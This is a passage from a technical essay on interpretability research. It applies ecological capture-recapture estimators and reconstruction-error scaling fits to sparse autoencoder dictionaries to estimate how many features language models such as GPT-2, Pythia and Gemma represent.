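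The completeness study can't settle the question either. When common features take most of the latents, the rarest feature found has a frequency proportional to $D^{-a}$, which is $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, this threshold would fall about 13-fold between the narrowest and widest Sonnet dictionaries, compared with about 11-fold under Zipf's law with one latent per feature. The study's curves overlap only approximately, so they can't distinguish the two predictions. The measured threshold is therefore compatible with either 12 million features with one latent each or far fewer features with many latents each.

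### What reconstruction error adds

If we can't count the missing features, we might at least measure how much of the model's activity the dictionary fails to reproduce. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this error to autoencoders of different widths on GPT-4. They scale the error so that always guessing the average activation scores 1. With 32 active latents per token, their formula becomes

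$$L(n) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second stays constant. At a million latents the error would be 0.36, and at a billion it would still be 0.25. Both figures are extrapolations, because the dictionaries in the fit were much smaller. A dictionary of 16 million latents was also trained, but the fit excludes it because training it until the error stopped improving would have taken too much computing.

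The constant is hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues had not expected one, and suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly learn. The limit on active latents probably contributes too, since the constant falls to 0.18 when 128 are active.

A dictionary could also reach a low error without having found the features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reproduce every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, but we would learn nothing from it about the model's structure. They also found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error. We would expect this if larger models have more features, but their activations may be harder to reproduce for other reasons.

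Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the error into parts. They used linear regression to predict an autoencoder's error from the original activation. They call the part that the regression can predict linear error and the rest nonlinear error. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token, nonlinear error stayed near 12.2% of the variance at every width. The total unexplained share followed the curve

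$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

where $W$ is the number of latents. Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking term to absent features, meaning those that a wider dictionary would learn. Their two fits give the following breakdown, in which the last row is an extrapolation:

| Latents | Total unexplained | Nonlinear error | Remaining linear error | Absent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.2% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
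| 1.05 million | 21.9% | 12.2% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 billion | 19.0% | 12.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% |

If nonlinear error consisted of features the dictionary had not yet learned, a new autoencoder should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues trained one on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small. A better method of choosing which latents are active reduced the total error by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that wider dictionaries may not be the only or best way to explain more of a model. At some other layers, though, nonlinear error fell somewhat as width increased.

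The absent-feature share is closer to a missing mass than to a count, because each feature contributes in proportion to its frequency and the square of its typical strength. Very rare features therefore add almost nothing. The share may also include error that missing features didn't cause, since a wider dictionary can reduce the error by splitting existing features into finer ones.

These fits each come from one layer, and Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometric Wall* that other layers behave differently. They used 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders to fit an error curve to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They also measured the shape of each layer's activations, including its curvature and the number of dimensions in which the activations vary locally (the intrinsic dimension). These measurements predicted how quickly the error falls with width better than the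 layer's depth alone did. According to the conference abstract, a relationship fitted to one model also predicts the results for the other.

Zaher and colleagues trained autoencoders on 150 artificial shapes so that they could vary dimension and curvature separately. Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width. The evidence from the language models is more limited because most layers have only two widths in common, too few to distinguish a constant error term from a slow decline. At the layers with three or more widths, the constant term was larger where dimension and curvature were higher. A sum of a few straight directions can only approximate a curved surface, so some error might remain even if the dictionary had a latent for every feature.

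### From an exponent to a total

In the allocation model, the exponent of the error curve is the smaller of $a-1$ and $\beta$. If the error falls because the dictionary is finding new features, we can read $a$ from the curve. Under an endless power law, Chao1 approaches a total of $K/(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma = 1/a$. The totals below use this formula, with $K$ set to the 12 million live latents of the widest Sonnet dictionary. Each value of $a$ is one plus the rate in the first column, except for the range from Peter and Søgaard.

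| Source of the exponent | $a$ | $K/(1-\sigma)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Peter and Søgaard's firing frequencies, Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 to 1.20 | 72 million to no limit |
| Loss of language models against their size, lower estimate | 1.07 | 183 million |
| Gao and colleagues, 32 active latents | 1.16 | 86 million |
| Gao and colleagues, 128 active latents | 1.22 | 66 million |
| Engels and colleagues | 1.32 | 50 million |
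| Loss of language models against their size, higher estimate | 1.34 | 47 million |
| Koriagin and colleagues | 1.49 | 37 million |

None of these exponents comes from Sonnet, and the calculation treats the dictionary as a random sample of the model's features. The two rows on language models assume that the models themselves learn features in order of frequency, so that their loss falls with size at a rate of $a-1$. The allocation paper suggests this but calls it highly speculative. The rows from Gao and colleagues concern the same model, yet the total changes by 20 million when the number of active latents changes. The frequencies of the model's features can't depend on that setting, so the exponent must partly reflect how the autoencoder works. If the exponent is really $\beta$, then $a$ could be larger than the table gives and the 12 million latents could represent far fewer features.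 Both would lower the total.

The allocation paper also measured firing frequencies in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. On a log-log plot of frequency against rank, the slopes were −0.57 and −0.74. The paper takes their magnitudes as estimates of $a-1$, which would make $a$ about 1.57 or 1.74 and the total number of features 33 or 28 million. But in the paper's own notation, frequency falls as $1/i^a$, so the slope should be $-a$, and $a$ would be 0.57 or 0.74. With an exponent below 1, the number of features must be finite, and the formula can't estimate it.

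There may be no single exponent. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithms of their latents' firing frequencies approximately follow a bell curve, in which case the slope steepens towards the rarest latents. If there is a single exponent, the total is most sensitive to it just above 1, where several of the measurements lie. Lowering $a$ from 1.10 to 1.05 raises the total from 132 million to 252 million, and an exponent of 1.009 would give Olah's 1.3 billion.

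## Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, and changing the seed that generates them can lead the same kind of autoencoder to learn different latents. A feature that one dictionary lacks may therefore have a latent in another. Capture-recapture methods can treat each dictionary as a trapping occasion and use the overlap between dictionaries to help estimate how many features all of them have missed.

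### Early attempts

In 2022, before SAEs were widely used, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge compared dictionaries to estimate the number of features. They trained SAEs of many widths on artificial data with 512 known features and on a language model with 31 million parameters. They expected a dictionary of the right width to contain the true features, and wider ones to contain the same features plus duplicates and dead latents. Dictionaries at or above the right width should then agree with each other, while one that was too narrow might blend several features in one latent and agree less.

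They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each latent in the narrower dictionary, they found the most similar latent in the wider one, then averaged these similarities. On the artificial data, agreement seems to have been highest for a dictionary with only half as many latents as there were features. We would expect this if dictionaries learn the most common features first, because a wider dictionary then contains everything in a narrower one. On the language model, the comparison was inconclusive, and they later suspected they had not trained the dictionaries for long enough. The width at which dead latents began to appear suggested about 100,000 features, but dead latents can also result from the training procedure.

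### The Lincoln–Petersen estimate

Comparing dictionaries of equal width allows a more precise calculation, the one behind the earlier estimate of 90 features from two dictionaries of 60 latents. If an ecologist marks $n_1$ animals and later catches $n_2$, $m$ of which have marks, the share of marks in the second catch should be close to the share of the whole population that the ecologist marked:

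$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Ecologists call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. For two dictionaries of $F$ latents with $m$ in common, it is $F^2/m$, or $F/s$ where $s$ is the share in common. Chao2 reduces to the same formula when there are two sampling units. The relative random error is about $(1-s)/\sqrt m$, which is well under 1% once the dictionaries share tens of thousands of latents.

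Random error is therefore a minor concern, but the estimate could still be far off if the formula's assumptions fail. The formula assumes that every feature has the same chance of getting a latent, that the dictionaries are independent, and that the matching rule correctly pairs latents for the same feature.

### How much dictionaries have in common

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose measured the overlap between SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, but with different starting weights. They used an algorithm to pair each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

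Dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their latents across seeds. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is therefore about 78,000 features, or 2.4 times the dictionary size. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%, which gives an estimate of about 437,000 features, or 3.3 times the dictionary size.

Training more dictionaries shows that the estimate for Pythia-160M can't be right if every latent is a feature. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. The nine dictionaries therefore contain about 103,000 latents that appear only once, more than the estimated total of 78,000 features. If every feature had the same 42% chance of getting a latent in each dictionary, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, of latents would have no match.

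Good–Turing predicts about 11,500 new latents in a tenth dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that as they added dictionaries, the share of unmatched latents fell but seemed to level off above zero. If it does, further dictionaries will keep adding new latents at a constant rate. A finite set of features would eventually run out, so either the number of features is very large or many of these latents are not features.

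In a much larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they measured a reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average rate was about 75%. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They found that 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, although another of their tables gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and width.

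From the average of 75%, Lincoln–Petersen gives about 21,800 features, or 1.3 times the width. The individual rates allow a better calculation. If feature $i$ gets a latent in a share $p_i$ of dictionaries, we can count each of its latents as $1/p_i$ features. The counts in one dictionary then add up, on average, to

$$\sum_i p_i \times \frac{1}{p_i} = N$$

A latent that appears in 1 of every 20 dictionaries therefore counts as 20 features. By the author's calculation, the unstable tenth of the latents alone would account for about twice as many features as the dictionary has latents, and the total would be at least 47,000. If the unstable latents reappear 1% of the time instead of 5%, they alone account for about 160,000 features. Nearly all the uncertainty about the total comes from the latents that are hardest to reproduce.

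Another way to use several dictionaries is to pool their latents, adding each one only if nothing similar is already in the pool, and see whether the pool stops growing. Gerasimov and colleagues build such pools to make more reproducible dictionaries. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask pooled latents from GPT-2 dictionaries of increasing width. Their pool held 1,425 latents after the first two dictionaries, which had widths of 768 and 1,536, and about 40,000 after seven, the widest of which had 49,152 latents. The pool was still growing almost in proportion to the width of the latest dictionary.

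### Training, width and sparsity

The estimates change greatly when researchers change the autoencoder but not the model. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of Pythia-70M and counted matches with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The overlap rose during training and reached 19.8% after 200 million activations. In dictionaries trained for many passes over only 12,288 distinct activations, about one latent in 27,000 had a match. Lincoln–Petersen would give an estimate of over 400 million features from this second overlap, which is so low because the dictionaries failed to train properly.

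However, longer training does not remove all the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share stopped falling at around 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly.

The estimate also depends on how many latents are active per token. For *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries of 8,192 latents at each of three sparsity levels. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of latents had a match in both of the other dictionaries. This fell to 56% with 128 active latents and 3.4% with 256. If matches in the two other dictionaries are independent, each share is the square of the overlap between two dictionaries, so the estimated total number of features rises from 10,200 with 64 active latents to 44,000 with 256.

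Most of that rise comes from latents that hardly ever fire. With 256 active latents, only 21% of the dictionary's latents fired at least 100 times in a test on 1.3 million tokens, and about 16% of those had a match in both other dictionaries. Using only the latents that fired at least 100 times reduces the estimate from 44,000 to 4,400, which is less than the estimate with 64 active latents. The rule for excluding dead latents can therefore change the estimate tenfold.

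Perhaps the strongest evidence against the idea that these estimates measure the model is that they grow with the width of the dictionaries. Li also trained dictionaries of only 2,048 latents on the same layer of Pythia-70M, with half as much training. Their overlap of 31% implies 6,700 features, while the wider dictionaries imply 83,000. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) includes dictionaries of two widths for the same layer of DINOv2, an image model. Doubling the width raises the estimate from 4,400 to 15,200.

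| Model | What changes | Estimated features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (Li) | Width from 2,048 to 16,384 | 6,700 to 83,000 |
| Pythia-70M (Li) | Distinct activations from 12,288 to 200 million | 440 million to 83,000 |
| Pythia-70M (Lim and colleagues) | Active latents from 64 to 256 | 10,200 to 44,000 |
| Pythia-70M (Lim and colleagues) | All latents to live latents only, with 256 active | 44,000 to 4,400 |
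| DINOv2 (Li) | Width from 3,072 to 6,144 | 4,400 to 15,200 |

The author calculated the estimates in the table from the published overlaps. They suggest that the Lincoln–Petersen method estimates, at best, how many features dictionaries of a given width can learn. Features too rare to get a latent at that width are missing from every dictionary, so they have no effect on the overlap.

Wider dictionaries do not always overlap less. Paulo and Belrose found that they did, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the share of unstable latents at the same layer fell from 8% to 5% as the width quadrupled. At one layer of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47%. The kind of autoencoder also matters. ReLU autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

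### The matching threshold

Raising the cosine similarity that counts as a match can only reduce the overlap and so increase the estimate. Many studies use 0.7. Bussmann and Leask say they chose this value "somewhat arbitrarily", but they also tested it by adding the latents of a 1,536-latent dictionary to a 768-latent one, one at a time. Of the 657 latents with no match above 0.7, 628 improved the reconstruction, which suggests that they contained new information. Of the 879 with a match, 598 made it worse, because the narrower dictionary already represented the same information. The other 281 improved it, so about a third of the latents with a match still added something.

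Studies also differ in which directions have to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a looser measure based on decoder directions alone and a stricter one that also uses the encoder. Letting several latents share one partner seems to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed sharing, then repeated the matching one-to-one and obtained nearly the same set of matched latents.

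There is good evidence that a threshold of 0.7 produces few accidental matches. Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary, and found no matches above 0.7. They also found that stable latents and their matches tend to fire on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match.

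Two latents can still match in direction without having the same effect on the model's output. In experiments on image models, Li removed a latent's contribution from the activations, did the same for its match in another dictionary, and compared the changes in the output. Depending on the model, layer and width, 12% to 70% of pairs had nearly the same effect. In the worst case, 20% of pairs had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, but only 12% of all pairs also passed the output test. Using that test as the matching rule would raise the estimate from about 31,000 features to 52,000.

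### Different directions in the same subspace

Even a perfect rule for matching directions can fail if dictionaries represent the same part of the activations differently. Suppose a model uses every direction in some two-dimensional plane. One dictionary might cover the plane with three latents 120° apart, and another with three latents halfway between those. Both sets can represent any point in the plane, but each latent is 60° from the nearest latents in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match. We would count six features that each appear in only one dictionary, and each new dictionary with a different rotation could add more of these singletons, even though the plane hasn't changed.

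Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every dictionary, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. If each dictionary has 100 latents, the average reappearance rate is 85% and Lincoln–Petersen gives 118 features. Counting each latent as $1/p_i$ features is more refined but gives 160, which is further from the true count, because this method treats latents that are hard to reproduce as evidence of other features like them.

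In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different dictionaries occupy similar subspaces, and a subspace fitted to one dictionary's unstable latents explains most of the variation among another's. But this subspace is much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension is about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable latents and 768 for the whole activation. Hundreds of dimensions can hold many distinct features, so sharing this subspace doesn't prove that the unstable latents are all redundant. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may produce some unstable latents.

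More direct evidence comes from trying to build one dictionary's latents from another's. For each decoder direction in a Pythia-70M dictionary, Li looked for a combination of up to 32 directions from a dictionary with a different seed that came within a fixed tolerance of it. A single direction was enough for 20% of latents, and a combination of two or more for another 51%. When he rotated the other dictionary at random, the method never succeeded, so the combinations are not just a result of having many directions to choose from. If we count these latents as already present in the other dictionary, the overlap rises from 20% to 71% and the estimate falls from about 82,000 features to 23,000.

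That may go too far, because a new feature can also lie close to a combination of old ones. The encoder directions, which help determine when a latent fires, were also much harder to rebuild. At the next layer of the model, combinations of any size rebuilt only 24% of them. Li's image experiments had a similar result. He tried to reproduce the effect of each latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in another dictionary. This succeeded for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of weakly matched pairs in each setting. Two dictionaries may therefore cover the same directions but divide the inputs between their latents differently. Many of the unmatched latents are not new if a feature is just a direction, but more of them count as new if a feature also has to fire on a particular set of inputs.

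Another result from Lim and colleagues fits poorly with the simplest version of this explanation. Latents in crowded parts of a dictionary, where many directions are close together, were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because training could arrive at more alternatives.

### A network that has learned nothing

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds, and most latents were unstable. They do not estimate the number of features, but an overlap of 1%, for example, would give a Lincoln–Petersen estimate of 1.6 million, 75 times the estimate for the trained model.

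A random network preserves some information about its input, so it may have some features, but it would be very odd if it had far more than the same network after training. A high estimate may therefore just mean that the autoencoder has no clear structure to find, so anyone who calculates one should repeat the calculation on a copy of the model with random weights. Checking whether the latents are interpretable is not a substitute, because automatically generated explanations of the random network's latents could also score well.

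### Correcting for spurious singletons

Biologists who survey microbes by sequencing their DNA have a similar problem. A sequencing error can make one copy of a common microbe's DNA look like a new species. Because errors rarely repeat exactly, most of these false species are singletons, and they inflate Chao's estimate.

Anne Chao and Chun-Huo Chiu proposed a correction in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (2016). It discards the observed $f_1$ and estimates the true number of singletons from the species seen two, three and four times, which errors affect much less. The ratio $f_r/\big((r+1)f_{r+1}\big)$ usually changes smoothly with $r$, so its values at $r=2$ and $r=3$ give an estimate at $r=1$:

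$$\frac{\hat f_1}{2f_2} = 2\,\frac{f_2}{3f_3} - \frac{f_3}{4f_4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat f_1 = \frac{4f_2^2}{3f_3} - \frac{f_2f_3}{2f_4}$$

Suppose we train ten dictionaries on a model with 10,000 features, and each feature has a 20% chance of getting a latent in any one dictionary. Each dictionary finds about 2,000 features and also has 500 spurious latents that match nothing in the others. The expected counts are then $f_1 = 7{,}684$, $f_2 = 3{,}020$, $f_3 = 2{,}013$ and $f_4 = 881$. Without a correction, Chao2 gives a total of 22,700. The correction formula estimates that about 2,590 of the singletons are genuine, close to the true 2,684, and using that number reduces the total to 9,800.

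The correction would be less reliable for real dictionaries. It assumes that errors produce only singletons, but the artificial features in a shared plane reappeared about a quarter of the time, so some of their latents would be counted in $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ as well. It also can't tell a spurious latent from one that represents a very rare feature. If the 500 extra latents in each dictionary came from a billion genuine features that rarely get a latent, the counts would be almost the same, and the correction would remove nearly all the evidence that those features exist.

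### Why the direction of the error is unknown

Spurious latents make the estimate too high, but the preference of dictionaries for common features makes it too low. Let $q$ be the share of latents that are spurious and match nothing. Let $\gamma^2$ be the variance of the features' chances of getting a latent, divided by the square of their average chance. If the dictionaries are otherwise independent, Lincoln–Petersen gives approximately

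$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{(1-q)^2\,(1+\gamma^2)}$$

When a quarter of the latents are spurious and all features have the same chance of getting a latent, the estimate is 1.8 times too high. There is no similar limit on how far the estimate can be too low, because $\gamma^2$ can be in the thousands if most features almost never get a latent.

The dictionaries are also not independent, which usually lowers the estimate. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every dictionary on the same data in the same order, and Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes latents easier to match. Public dictionaries can have even more in common. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same random seed.

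The unstable latents found so far also fire much more often than the features in the coffee-shop argument. In Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, they fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, or about one in 550, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Word fragments often triggered them, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. They therefore look more like alternative ways of dividing up spelling than a sample of obscure facts.

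For GPT-2, the average overlap of 75% is consistent with very different numbers of features. For example, every dictionary might find the same 12,288 features and have 4,096 other latents. If these other latents are all spurious and never match, the model has 12,288 features. If they are a random selection from 100,000 rare features, it has about 112,000, and if they come from a billion, it has about a billion. Lincoln–Petersen gives between 21,500 and 21,900 in all three cases. Training 96 dictionaries would reveal the 100,000 rare features, since each would appear about four times. It would hardly help to distinguish a billion rare features from spurious latents, because almost none of the rare features would appear twice.
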